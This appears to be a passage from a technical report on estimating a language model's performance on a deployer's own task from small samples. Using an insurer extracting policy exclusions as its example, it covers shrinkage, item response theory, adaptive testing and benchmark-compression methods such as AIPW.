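The good proxy was the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly. The insurer has no such record for its policies, and creating one would require the right answer for every policy, which would make the estimate unnecessary. With two weaker proxies, each based on a single earlier model's answers, the error was still 7.0 to 7.2 points. Those two models predicted phi-4's success on individual questions about equally well, but one was much more useful for predicting its average on each task. An insurer choosing between two judging models should therefore check how well each tracks differences between tasks, as well as how often it agrees with staff on single policies.

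A second experiment was closer to the insurer's position. Kawano and colleagues used 68,371 responses from 21 language models. Users had rated their satisfaction with each response on a 100-point scale, and a small model predicted each rating from the conversation. The researchers divided the responses into 63 groups by language model and type of conversation, and again sampled a tenth of the responses. The typical error fell from 2.5 points for direct estimates to 2.3 with the small model's predictions and shrinkage, and to 1.9 when each group's estimate also drew on other groups with the same language model. Adding details of the conversations, such as response length, reduced the error to 1.5 in the best version.

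How much to borrow, and from which tasks, is partly a matter of judgement. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a model in which each subdomain's estimate borrows only from other subdomains in the same domain. Kawano and colleagues instead estimate from the data how much each level of grouping matters. They also developed a way to compare candidate methods by holding back part of the sample. Because the held-back results are noisy, the procedure overstated the chosen method's error fourfold without a correction. The corrected estimate was within about 7% of the true figure.

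Results from similar models can help evaluators decide when to stop testing. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a procedure that pools results across items and stops testing a model on a task once the interval for the model's overall success rate is narrow enough.

None of these methods can correct for a biased sample. When Kawano and colleagues deliberately sampled user-rejected responses at twice the rate of others, the bias did not shrink as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals missed the truth far more than 5% of the time. If the insurer's 20 policies are ones that staff complained about, extra data from related tasks will not correct the estimate.

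### Several clients of one model

Other companies that have bought the same model are another source of evidence, and they may be willing to share averages but not documents. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this situation. Each company reports only the model's average result for each group of cases, the number of cases in the group and an estimate of the variance.

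SureMap assumes that a group's success rate is the sum of several effects. Suppose the insurer divides its policies by type (standard, amended or bespoke) and by line of business (home or motor). The rate for bespoke home policies is the sum of a starting value, a shift common to all groups, an effect of being bespoke, an effect of being a home policy, and an effect particular to bespoke home policies. Each kind of effect has its own standard deviation. If policy type matters a lot and line of business hardly at all, the estimate for bespoke home policies borrows evidence mainly from bespoke motor policies.

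The method chooses these standard deviations with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the error of a shrunken estimate without knowing the true value. For one group, it is

(shrunken − direct)² − v + 2v × (change in the shrunken estimate per unit change in the direct estimate).

More shrinkage increases the first term and reduces the last, and the method picks the standard deviations that give the lowest total over all groups. In the simplest case, where every task has the same sampling variance and the same weight, this gives the same weight as the formula for tau above. The method needs no held-out data, which helps when samples are small. But it assumes that the direct estimates have roughly normal errors, and SureMap lost its lead over older methods when Khodak and colleagues tried it on a measure with many extreme values.

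Khodak and colleagues first tested SureMap for a single client, with people grouped by race, sex and age. SureMap estimated error rates clearly more accurately than the alternatives for a classifier of hospital patients and for a Llama model that guessed people's incomes from census data. The gains were largest in small groups. For a speech-recognition model, it was about as accurate as a version of the James–Stein method.

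With several clients, SureMap takes the starting value for each group from the other clients' results. In one test, the "clients" were 50 US states and territories using an income classifier trained on data from California. When each had a tenth of its data, the method roughly halved the error of the direct estimates for a typical client and increased it for only two. In the other test, Khodak and colleagues divided speech recordings among 20 artificial clients, and the error fell by a factor of 2 to 3.5 for every client. One additional client was enough to improve on the best single-client method.

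These gains are larger than those Fogliato and colleagues found, probably because all the clients used the model for the same job. For the insurer, the equivalent would be results from other insurers that use the same model to extract exclusion clauses. The model's developer is well placed to collect such results and share their averages. Results from a hospital that uses the model to summarise patients' notes could be much less informative, and the SureMap experiments did not test borrowing between such different uses.

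### Unusual tasks

The main objection to shrinkage is that it is least accurate for the tasks that differ most from the rest. It minimises the average error over many tasks, whereas the insurer cares about one. Suppose exclusion clauses are unusually hard and the model's true success rate on them is 60%. With tau at 10 points, the combined estimate would average 73%, 13 points too high. Its typical error would be about 14 points, compared with 11 for the direct estimate.

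In the insurer's example, shrinkage improves the estimate only if the true success rate is within about 17 points of the prediction. If true rates are normally distributed around their predictions with a standard deviation (tau) of 10 points, about 8% of tasks fall outside that range. These may be the tasks that matter most, because a deployer has more reason to worry when a model does unusually badly.

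The intervals have the same problem. Fogliato and colleagues point out that their intervals have the stated coverage on average over all tasks, but not necessarily for any particular task. In the example, an interval of 14 points either side of the combined estimate would contain the true value more than 99% of the time for a task at 85%, but only about 59% of the time for a task at 60%. Conformal methods for small areas can relax the assumption of a normal curve, but that does not by itself correct the coverage for an unusual task. Khodak and colleagues add that shrinkage makes groups look more alike than they are, so it can hide a group that a model serves badly.

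Average coverage is enough for a deployer that has no reason to think its task is unusual, because it can treat the task as a random member of the family. An insurer that sells complicated policies does have a reason. It can use its own test results to check roughly whether the prediction suits its task. With a tau of 10 points, the direct estimate and the prediction should typically differ by √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, so the insurer's gap of 15 is ordinary. If the model had got only 8 of the 20 policies right, the gap would be 45 points, about three times the typical size, and the insurer would do better to drop the prediction and rely on its own tests.

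It is better to use information about what makes a task unusual. If a regression predicts 70% for complicated policies, shrinking towards 70% does much less harm than shrinking towards 85%. But the regression has to describe the data reasonably well. *Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) estimated the accuracy of medical risk models for small groups of patients by fitting a statistical model to the risk scores of all patients. The estimates improved most for the smallest groups. When the risk scores depended on combinations of characteristics, however, a model that only added up separate effects had much larger errors than the direct estimates. Checking the model against held-back data revealed the problem, and Miller and colleagues recommend using direct estimates when no model passes that check.

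Another response is to borrow less where groups differ more, which statisticians call dynamic borrowing. The US does not publish national school test averages for any group with fewer than 62 students in a state. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (Yavuz and Kaplan, 2026) studies how to estimate these missing averages. A standard model lets each state have its own overall level but assumes that a characteristic such as family income has the same effect in every state. Yavuz and Kaplan's model gives each effect its own spread across states, so it borrows heavily from other states for stable effects and very little for effects that vary.

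In simulations of mathematics scores, the 95% intervals from the dynamic borrowing model contained the true average 93% of the time, whether the states were similar or dissimilar. The standard model's intervals contained it 72% of the time for similar states and 50% for dissimilar ones. But dynamic borrowing had a larger average error on the 500-point scale, at 10.8 points against 5.2 for similar states and 10.7 against 7.5 for dissimilar ones. Much of the extra error came from groups with three students or fewer. For groups of roughly 10 to 30 students, the size closest to the insurer's 20 policies, dynamic borrowing was slightly more accurate for dissimilar states (an average error of 7.8 against 8.7) but less accurate for similar ones (7.5 against 4.5).

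Dynamic borrowing gives intervals that better reflect the uncertainty, but it loses some of the benefit of borrowing. In the simulations, it was no more precise than direct estimation. It did better on real results from 78 countries in the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, where its intervals for the smallest groups were 28% narrower than the direct ones. Yavuz and Kaplan also found that an ordinary model gave nearly the same results once they allowed its effects to differ between countries, so the improvement came from that flexibility and not from how their model regulates borrowing. The 78 countries provided enough data to learn how much each effect varied, but with only eight related tasks, the insurer would have to rely much more on its prior assumptions.

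### Tasks from outside the benchmark

The resampling experiments show that these methods recover a known answer from a small part of the data. But in every experiment on language models described here, the tasks being estimated came from the same dataset as the tasks that supplied the extra evidence. The true value for each topic was the score on its full set of questions. Even the user ratings came from one collection of conversations, with samples from every group.

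A tau estimated from benchmark topics therefore does not account for the insurer's own documents, prompt and marking standard, so it may be too small. The combined estimate would then give too much weight to the headline score, and its interval would be too narrow. Kawano and colleagues say their model can produce an estimate for a type of task with no test results, but they leave open when such an estimate would be reliable.

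For this reason, the insurer's eight earlier extraction tasks are more useful for estimating tau than eight topics from a benchmark. The gaps between the headline score and the results on the insurer's tasks reflect its documents, prompts and marking. A deployer that records such results can estimate directly how far headline scores tend to be from results on its own work.

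## Item response theory: separating model ability from item difficulty

A model may do worse on the insurer's policies than on a benchmark because the policies are harder. Shrinkage accounts for such gaps only through their typical size, tau. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, gives every item a difficulty and every test taker an ability on the same scale. If the insurer knew how difficult its policies were on that scale, it could predict a new model's success rate on them from the model's benchmark results.

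### The logistic model

The standard formula is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty))).

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding on an item whose difficulty equals the model's ability. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. When a = 1, ability minus difficulty equals the logit of the chance of success.

Suppose a = 1 for every item and the insurer's model has an ability of 1.5. On benchmark items with a difficulty of −0.25, its success rate is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.75)), or 85%. On policies with a difficulty of 1.0, it is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or 62%. The insurer's own result of 14 out of 20 corresponds to a difficulty of about 0.65, with a standard error of about 0.5. This estimate is compatible with a difficulty of 1.0 and only just compatible with −0.25.

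The one-parameter version, or Rasch model, assumes that all items have the same discrimination, so the number of correct answers contains all the information about a model's ability. A headline score would therefore be enough to estimate ability if someone had published the difficulties of the benchmark's items. The two-parameter version gives each item its own discrimination, so estimating ability requires the result on each item.

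A three-parameter version adds a guessing rate c, the chance of success for a model with very low ability:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty))).

This matters when the benchmark is multiple-choice and the local task is not. With four options and c = 0.25, a score of 85% means the logistic part of the formula is only 80%. If the difficulties stay the same, the model's estimated ability drops from 1.5 to about 1.1, and its predicted success rate on the insurer's policies drops from 62% to 53%.

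A fourth parameter sets a ceiling below 100%, for items that even the strongest models sometimes get wrong. More parameters do not always help. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) found that the two- and three-parameter versions predicted answers no better than the Rasch model, probably because there were too few models to estimate the extra parameters well. But in *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a neural network that estimates the parameters worked best with all four.

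Multidimensional versions give each model several abilities. With two of them,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a_1 × ability_1 + a_2 × ability_2 − difficulty))).

Suppose the model has an ability of 2.5 at reading plain text and 0.5 at working out how clauses interact. Benchmark items weight the two abilities at 0.9 and 0.1, the insurer's policies weight them at 0.3 and 0.7, and all items have a difficulty of 0.6. The success rates are again 85% and 62%, but this time the gap arises because the policies depend more on the model's weaker ability, not because they are harder.

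The two explanations lead to different predictions for the next model. Suppose it scores 94% on the benchmark. If a single ability explains the scores, its success rate on the insurer's policies would be 82%. If the improvement came entirely from better reading of plain text, that rate would be only 70%.

### Fitting abilities and difficulties

Estimating the item parameters is called calibration. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, containing 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, describe a standard procedure that alternates between rows and columns. For the two-parameter version it works as follows:

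1. Make a first guess at each item's difficulty, such as ln((1 − m) / m), where m is the share of models that got it right. An item that 73% of models got right starts at about −1.
2. Hold the item parameters fixed and find the ability that makes each model's row of results most probable. If all discriminations are equal, this is the ability at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number.
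3. Hold the abilities fixed and find the difficulty and discrimination that make each item's column most probable.
4. Shift and stretch the scale so that, for example, the abilities have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This step is necessary because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty changes none of the probabilities.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimates settle.

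Evaluators can then place a new model on the scale using only step 2. Truong and colleagues use a variant that estimates difficulties first, averaging over a normal distribution of possible abilities.

In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu found that errors in item parameters shrink with the square root of the number of models, and errors in ability with the square root of the number of items. Benchmarks often have thousands of items but results from only tens or hundreds of models, so item parameters are usually less certain than abilities. If a = 1 and the models' abilities are known and close to an item's difficulty, the standard error of that difficulty is about 2 / √N for N models, or 0.2 with 100 models and 0.4 with 25.

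### Items with no response history

No other model has attempted the insurer's policies, so their columns in the table are empty and calibration cannot estimate their difficulty. A rough guess is not accurate enough. If the true difficulty is 1.0 and the guess is off by 0.5, the predicted success rate is 50% or 73% instead of 62%. To keep the error below 5 percentage points, the insurer needs to know the average difficulty to within about 0.2.

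Truong and colleagues' remedy is to predict an item's difficulty from its text. They collected results from 172 language models on 217,268 questions in 22 datasets. They put a short description of the dataset before each question and used Llama-3-8B to convert the text into 4,096 numbers, which a linear formula turns into a difficulty. During calibration, they adjusted the formula's weights, instead of a separate difficulty for each item, to make the observed answers as probable as possible. The formula can then assign a difficulty to a question that no model has answered.

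They judged the predictions mainly by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the method gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what random guessing would achieve. On held-out questions, predicted difficulties gave an AUC close to the one from difficulties estimated in the ordinary way.

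This is encouraging, but it does not tell the insurer the typical error in predicted difficulty. Truong and colleagues report errors of 0.12 and 0.15, but these are for a program that writes new questions to a requested difficulty. The errors measure the gap between the requested difficulty and the difficulty the formula predicts for the new question, not how models actually performed on it. The held-out questions also came from the same 22 datasets as the questions used to fit the formula, whereas the insurer's policies would be a new dataset.

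A formula can also have a good AUC but predict a badly wrong success rate, because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If the formula underestimated the difficulty of every policy by 1.0, the insurer would expect a success rate of 82% instead of 62%, but the order of the policies, and therefore the AUC, would stay the same.

Conversely, predicting a 62% chance for every policy would give exactly the right success rate but an AUC of only 0.5. Truong and colleagues also used a model's answers to 50 questions to predict its answers to 50 others. The Rasch model had an average AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for the plain average score, so difficulties help predict which questions a model gets right. But the average score predicts the same chance of success on every question, so its AUC would be 0.5 however well it estimated the success rate.

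In an experiment more relevant to the insurer, Truong and colleagues scored a model on sets of 100 questions that were either all easy or all hard. The plain averages were often far from the model's result on the full dataset, but the range of ability estimates from IRT included the full-dataset value. So IRT can correct for a difference in difficulty when the difficulties are estimated from real responses. This has not been tested with difficulties predicted for a new kind of document.

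The insurer needs only the average difficulty of its policies, and averaging reduces random errors but not an error shared by all the predictions. If each prediction has an independent random error of about 1.0, the average over 100 policies has an error of only about 0.1. But if the formula underestimates the difficulty of insurance policies by 0.5 on average, including more policies doesn't reduce that error.

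In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou and colleagues replaced each item's identity with a numerical summary of its text, and the share of answers their network predicted correctly fell from 80.0% to 78.1%. They argue that items with similar wording need not be similarly difficult, which is a reason to doubt that text is a good guide to difficulty. However, the network was trained on other models' answers to the same items, so the experiment does not show how well text predicts the difficulty of a new item.

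The insurer could also create the missing history itself by running 16 older models, whose abilities are known from benchmarks, on the 20 policies its staff have already checked. Marking the outputs should be fairly quick, because the staff have already worked out the right answers. If the models' errors were independent, the insurer could use the 320 results to estimate the average difficulty of these policies to within about 0.1. Because the 20 policies are only a sample, there is a further error of about 0.2 if difficulty varies between policies with a standard deviation of 1. Together, these errors come to about 6 percentage points in the predicted success rate, compared with 10 for the direct test.

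The main benefit would come later, when the insurer could reuse the calibration to predict each new model's performance from its benchmark results. This works only if ability on the benchmark carries over to the insurer's policies.

### Tests across benchmarks

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, tested whether abilities carry over from one mathematics benchmark to another. They divided mathematical skill into 35 abilities, such as algebra and multi-step problem solving. A language model labelled each question with the abilities it requires, and experts checked a tenth of the labels. The researchers then estimated the abilities of 41 models on one benchmark and predicted their answers on another. Three benchmarks (MMLU-MATH, MMLU-Pro-MATH and MATH500) gave six pairs, counting each direction separately, and the AUC for individual models ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 across them.

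This method needs only labels for the new items, not a response history, so the insurer could apply it to its own policies. But the study gave every new question the same neutral difficulty and discrimination, so the predictions differed only because the questions required different abilities. The predictions could rank questions but couldn't show whether the second benchmark was harder overall, which is what the insurer wants to know about its policies. The comparison methods were also easy to beat. With identical difficulties, a single-ability model predicts the same chance of a correct answer for every question, so its AUC has to be 0.5.

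Dividing ability into 35 parts also requires a lot of data. Only 19 of the abilities had more than 10 questions in all three benchmarks. For 14 of those 19, the models' estimated abilities had a rank correlation above 0.5 in every comparison between benchmarks. That is moderate agreement, even though all three benchmarks test mathematics. The difference between a public legal benchmark and one insurer's policies could be much larger.

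### Adaptive item choice and continuous scores

Adaptive testing uses item difficulties to choose what to ask next. An item tells evaluators most about a model's ability when they are least sure of the result. For the two-parameter version, the amount of information is

a² × P(correct) × (1 − P(correct)).

For the insurer's model and items with discrimination a = 1, the Fisher information is 0.25 for an item with a difficulty of 1.5 and 0.13 for one with a difficulty of −0.25. Evaluators would need about twice as many of the easier items to estimate the model's ability equally well.

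In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025), the evaluator updates the ability estimate after each answer and then picks the remaining item with the most information. The researchers calibrated items from six benchmarks on 102 models and tested the method on six other models at many stages of their training. They used each score on one benchmark to predict the model's rank on another that tests a similar capability. These were the average errors, in places:

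| Items used | Plain average, random items | IRT ability, random items | IRT ability, adaptive items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Choosing items adaptively helps most when few items are used. With 500 items, it hardly improves on random choice, and the predicted rank is still off by about eight places. Measuring a model more accurately on one benchmark therefore improves predictions of its rank on another only up to a point.

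An adaptive test chooses items that the model has about a 50% chance of answering correctly, so a strong model and a weak one may both get about half of them right. An insurer therefore can't use the share of correct answers as a success rate. To estimate one, the insurer would have to combine the model's estimated ability with the difficulties of a representative set of its policies. Compressed benchmarks such as tinyBenchmarks also use IRT, to estimate a full benchmark score from a few items.

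Many tasks, such as extraction scored by F1, give partial credit. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extends adaptive testing to scores anywhere between 0 and 1. The logistic formula now gives the expected score, μ, and scores vary around it with variance k × μ × (1 − μ), where k measures how noisy the scoring is. The variance is largest when μ is 0.5, as with right-or-wrong items.

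The method used only 2% of the items to rank new models on tasks such as summarising and translation. Its rankings had a Kendall's tau (a measure of agreement between rankings) of 0.75 with the full results, 0.13 higher than with random items. These figures leave out the work of calibration, which is offset only after about 70 model evaluations. An insurer that compares a few models a year would probably not reach that number. The insurer also needs to know whether the best model is good enough, which a ranking does not show.

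### One scale for all models

A single ability per model predicts held-out answers nearly as well as a separate ability for each dataset. Truong and colleagues got an AUC of 0.83 when they gave each model one ability for all 22 datasets, and 0.87 when they gave it a separate one for each dataset. But the AUC pools all the questions, and much of it comes from knowing which questions are hard for every model. A model could still be much better or worse on one dataset than its overall ability suggests.

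Other studies give more reason for caution. Hofmann and colleagues got better results from a separate scale for each benchmark than from one scale for all six. Takayama and Shimizu analyzed individual MMLU subjects using records from more than 6,500 models. If a single ability explained the answers in a subject, one factor should account for most of the correlation between items. The largest factor accounted for 64% of the variation in high-school psychology but only 26% in abstract algebra and 21% in high-school mathematics. In high-school mathematics, 121 of the 270 questions had an estimated discrimination of zero, meaning more able models were no more likely to get them right.

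Some kinds of model also have consistent strengths. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, estimated models' abilities separately for each part of seven benchmarks. Reward models, which developers train to judge other models' answers, did better than their average ability implied at choosing which of several answers was preferable, and worse on factual questions. The differences were typically 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of ability across models.

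IRT can explain only part of the between-task spread, tau. Some tasks are harder for every model, and knowing their difficulty accounts for that part. The rest comes from a particular model being unusually good or bad at a task for its overall ability, which even accurate difficulty estimates cannot predict alone. The insurer can detect this in its own tests if the results differ from the IRT prediction by more than sampling error would explain.

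Estimated ability also depends on how evaluators run the test. Takayama and Shimizu had MMLU results for 22 models from two sources. One recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the other marked its generated answer right or wrong. The second tended to give higher ability estimates. Much of the difference seems to come from the scoring, because counting the most probable option as the model's answer brought the two sources much closer. Evaluators should therefore be careful when combining calibrations based on probabilities with headline scores based on right-or-wrong marking.

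The scale is least reliable for the newest models. Zhou and colleagues analysed 11 benchmarks in *Lost in Benchmarks?* and found that item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models had abilities above 3.0. Hofmann and colleagues also point out that if no model in the calibration set could solve certain items, the fit gives them all essentially the same maximum difficulty, so these estimates can't be used to predict which items would be harder for a stronger model. Evaluators therefore have to recalibrate as models improve.

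### Overlapping items

IRT normally assumes that, given a model's ability and the item parameters, success on one item is independent of success on another. Items that share a passage, template or standard wording break this assumption, as well as the independence assumption behind ordinary error bars.

To see the effect, take the difference between each actual result and the chance that IRT predicted. If these differences have an average correlation of r between items, and the items are otherwise equally informative, then n items are worth about

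n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

independent ones. With r = 0.001, a benchmark of 1,000 items is worth about 500, and no number of extra items of the same kind could make it worth more than 1,000. Even a correlation too small to notice between any two items can therefore halve the information in a large benchmark. It hardly matters for a test of 20 policies, but if many of them share a wording and r is 0.1, the 20 are worth only about 7.

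Measuring r is difficult, though, because estimates of such small correlations are very noisy without many items and many models.

Models also overlap, since developers often build one model from another or train them on similar data. Land and Bikel left out models whose right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.8 or more with another model's. They warn that the 114 models they kept still amount to fewer than 114 independent ones. The uncertainty in item difficulties is therefore larger than the formula 2 / √N gives. The same would be true of the insurer's calibration if several of its 16 older models came from one developer.

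### Faulty items

If an item's answer key is wrong, a good model loses marks for a right answer. Ordinary IRT may treat the item as very hard or poorly discriminating. Land and Bikel used this pattern to look for errors in 20,986 items from benchmarks of factual questions and preferences between answers. They fitted each item's curve twice, once assuming that the strongest models nearly always match the key and once assuming that they nearly always contradict it. They flagged an item if the second curve fitted better.

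This flagged 874 items, about 5% of those they could fit. A check that used GPT-5.4 to weigh the judgements of several strong models found that 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the others. These rates imply that about 6% or 7% of the items were unsound. The check was not fully independent, because the flags also relied on strong models' results. Many of the errors came from automatic labelling rules or from older datasets that benchmark makers had copied without checking.

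The method flagged fewer than 1% of the items in a set of school mathematics questions but 32% in the hardest chat section of RM-Bench, a test for reward models. Adaptive testing avoids many faulty items because it favours those with high discrimination. In Hofmann and colleagues' experiments with MMLU, random sets of 100 questions contained an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.01 for adaptive sets.

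Even a few faulty items can distort a prediction for a different task. Suppose 5% of the benchmark's items have a wrong answer key, and the insurer's model never gives the keyed answer on them. Its score of 85% then means it answered 89% of the sound items correctly. If the sound items have a difficulty of −0.25, the model's ability is about 1.9 instead of 1.5, and its predicted success rate on the insurer's policies rises from 62% to 71%.

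Errors in the insurer's own marking matter even more, because one wrong reference answer among 20 policies changes the direct estimate by 5 percentage points. If several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the staff's, someone should reread the policy before counting the models' answer as a failure.

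## Tests of predicting a full score from a few items

Item response theory uses older models' results to learn more from a new model's answers to a few items. Researchers have most often tested this idea by predicting a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a small part of it, which is an easier problem than the insurer's. They call this kind of prediction benchmark compression or efficient benchmarking, and they do it mainly to reduce costs. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cites over 4,000 GPU-hours, or more than $10,000 in fees, for running one model on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks.

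The experiments all have much the same design. Researchers take a benchmark on which many models have answered every item and divide the models into source models and target models. They give a prediction method the full results of the source models but only a few answers, often 50, from each target model. The method predicts each target model's full score, and the researchers compare the prediction with the actual score to calculate the exact error.

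The simplest method is to pick items at random and take the plain average of their scores. For a model with a full score of 70%, this estimate is off by about 5 percentage points on average with 50 items, and by nearly 4 with 100. More elaborate methods need a smaller error than this to be worth using.

### An early success

Maia Polo and colleagues claimed that 100 well-chosen items per dataset were enough to predict full scores with an average error of about 2 points. For MMLU, that means running 100 items instead of 14,000.

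They fitted an item response model to the source models' answers and sorted the items into 100 clusters with similar parameters. They tested the target on the most central item in each cluster, weighted each item by its cluster's size, and used the item response model to predict the target's results on the untested items. The final estimate was a weighted average of the target's score on the tested items and the score from these predictions. The weight on the tested items was the shrinkage weight g, with the typical error of the item response predictions in place of tau.

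The largest set of results covered 395 models from a public leaderboard. When Maia Polo and colleagues randomly chose which models' scores to predict, the error on MMLU was below 4 points for every model but one, which had an extremely low score. The average error was still about 2 points when they predicted scores for the most recent quarter of the models. They warned that errors could be larger if capabilities increased rapidly, and recommended regularly updating the chosen items with data from newer models.

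Later methods had even smaller reported errors. *DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) chose the items on which the source models disagreed most, because an item that every model gets right doesn't help distinguish them. It also predicted scores from the target model's raw outputs, such as the probability it gave to each option, instead of only whether it was right. On MMLU, the method cut the computation needed for evaluation by 99.3%, with an error of 1.07 points.

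### Similar models and stronger models

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, ran the broadest test of whether such results hold for new models. They compared 11 methods, including the plain average, on 19 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they had full results from at least 84 models and let each method see at most 50 of a target model's answers.

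In the first experiment, a random 75% of the models were sources and the rest were targets, so the two groups were alike. This is interpolation, or prediction within the range of known cases. The combined estimate from *tinyBenchmarks* had an average error 30% lower than the plain average, the best result for any earlier method. But a much simpler method cut the error by 37%. It picks items at random and predicts the full score with a regression:

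predicted score = w_0 + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_50 x_50,

where x_i is 1 if the model got item i right and 0 if not. The weights are those that best reproduce the source models' full scores, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. Statisticians call this ridge regression. Trying 10,000 random sets of items and keeping the best one improved the cut only to 42%, so the choice of items mattered much less than the regression.

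The second experiment tested extrapolation, or prediction outside the known range. The weakest half of the models were the sources and the strongest 30% were the targets. These are the average errors, in percentage points:

| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random items with ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
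| Combined estimate from *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Ridge regression went from one of the best methods to one of the worst, with an error about three times that of the plain average. Of the ten alternatives, only AIPW still had a lower average error than the plain average.

The regression fails for at least two reasons. The first is that it shrinks predictions towards the source models' average. Suppose the source models average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A score on 50 items has a standard error of about 7 points, so the best prediction for models like these moves the score a third of the way towards 50%. For a new model with a true score of 85%, the prediction would typically be about 73%.

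The second reason is that the regression gives zero weight to any item that every source model failed, because such an item does not help explain the differences between their scores. Solving it therefore does not raise a stronger model's predicted score. Testing more items of the same kind does not fix this, which may be why the error was still 11.1 points with 200 items.

The *tinyBenchmarks* method did fairly well on recent models in its own tests, which does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' results. They made every target model stronger than every source model, whereas a recent model is not necessarily stronger than all the older ones, especially on a leaderboard with many small open models. Even with stronger targets, the method was only slightly worse than the plain average, probably because its estimate is partly an average of real answers.

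### Predicting every item and correcting the result

AIPW stands for augmented inverse propensity weighting, a technique that statisticians developed for missing data. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to benchmarks by treating the untested items as the missing data. For a benchmark of N items, it works as follows:

1. Draw n items at random, run the target model on them and mark the answers.
2. Fit a ridge regression to these n items. For each item, the inputs are the source models' results and the output is the target's result. In effect, the regression learns which source models the target resembles.
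3. Use the regression to predict the target's result on all N items, including the tested ones.
4. Correct the target's average on the tested items for how easy or hard those items were:

estimate = average result on tested items + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction on untested items − average prediction on tested items).

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the target gets 40 of 50 right, or 80%. The predictions average 78% on the tested items and 74% on the other 950, so the tested items seem easier than the rest. The estimate for the full benchmark is 80% + 0.95 × (74% − 78%), or 76.2%, where 0.95 is the share of items not tested.

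This is another form of the prediction-powered formula from the section on small-area estimation. It uses predictions based on other models' results instead of a judge's grades.

The estimate is consistent, meaning its error shrinks towards zero as n grows, even if the predictions are poor. If every prediction is 20 points too low, both averages in the brackets are 20 points too low and the mistake cancels out. If the regression predicts the same chance of success for every item, the term in brackets is zero and the estimate is the plain average. Because the tested items are a random sample, the two average predictions tend to differ only by chance or because the tested items were easier or harder.

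The ordinary regression lacks this protection because it learns from weaker models how answers relate to full scores, then applies that relationship to a model outside their range. AIPW uses the target's own answers to predict its results on other items from the same benchmark, which resemble the tested items on average however strong the target is.

Poor predictions still reduce the benefit. When the n tested items are a small part of the benchmark, the variance falls by up to the square of the correlation between predicted and actual results. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the variance by 25% and the typical error by 13%, close to the 12.6% that Zhang and colleagues found for stronger targets. The 30% reduction in error for similar models corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. A model's answers are harder to predict when it differs from all the source models.

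The researchers checked this by measuring how much more often than expected by chance each target was right and wrong on the same items as the source models. For almost every method, including AIPW, estimation errors tended to be larger for less similar targets. The plain average, which doesn't use the source models, showed no such pattern.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a plain average of twice as many items beats every method. Their average errors support this for stronger targets, where the error was 3.1 points for a plain average of 100 random items and 4.0 for AIPW with 50, but not for similar models, where it was 3.3 for a plain average of 100 items and 2.9 for ridge regression with 50. Doubling the sample reduces the error of a plain average by only about 29%, so a method that cuts it by 37% without extra items should be more accurate.

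### Follow-ups in 2026

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, improved the regression for similar models. Their method starts with the item whose results are most informative about the full score, then repeatedly adds the item with the highest ratio of information about the full score to overlap with the items already chosen. The regression also uses pairs of items, because getting two particular items right may be more informative about a model than the two results considered separately.

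In their main comparison with AIPW, Bowyer and colleagues used 30 source models and a tenth of the items from each of seven benchmarks. When the source models covered the whole range of scores, their new method had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 2.8 for the plain average and 2.4 for AIPW. When the sources came from the weaker half of the models and the targets were the strongest 30%, the new method's error rose to 10.5 points, compared with 3.1 for the plain average and 2.9 for AIPW. They call AIPW the best method for this case, and it has the lowest error in their tables, but the 95% intervals for AIPW and the plain average overlap. They advise against using their own method on models much stronger or weaker than the sources.

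Weak sources also made the new method worse at ranking the target models. It put about 8% of pairs in the wrong order with representative sources and about 24% with weak ones, where it made twice as many errors as the plain average.

Bowyer and colleagues also tested removing a whole family of models, such as all those based on Qwen or Llama, from the sources and using that family as the targets. The error hardly changed, so an unfamiliar developer seems to add much less error than an unfamiliar level of ability.

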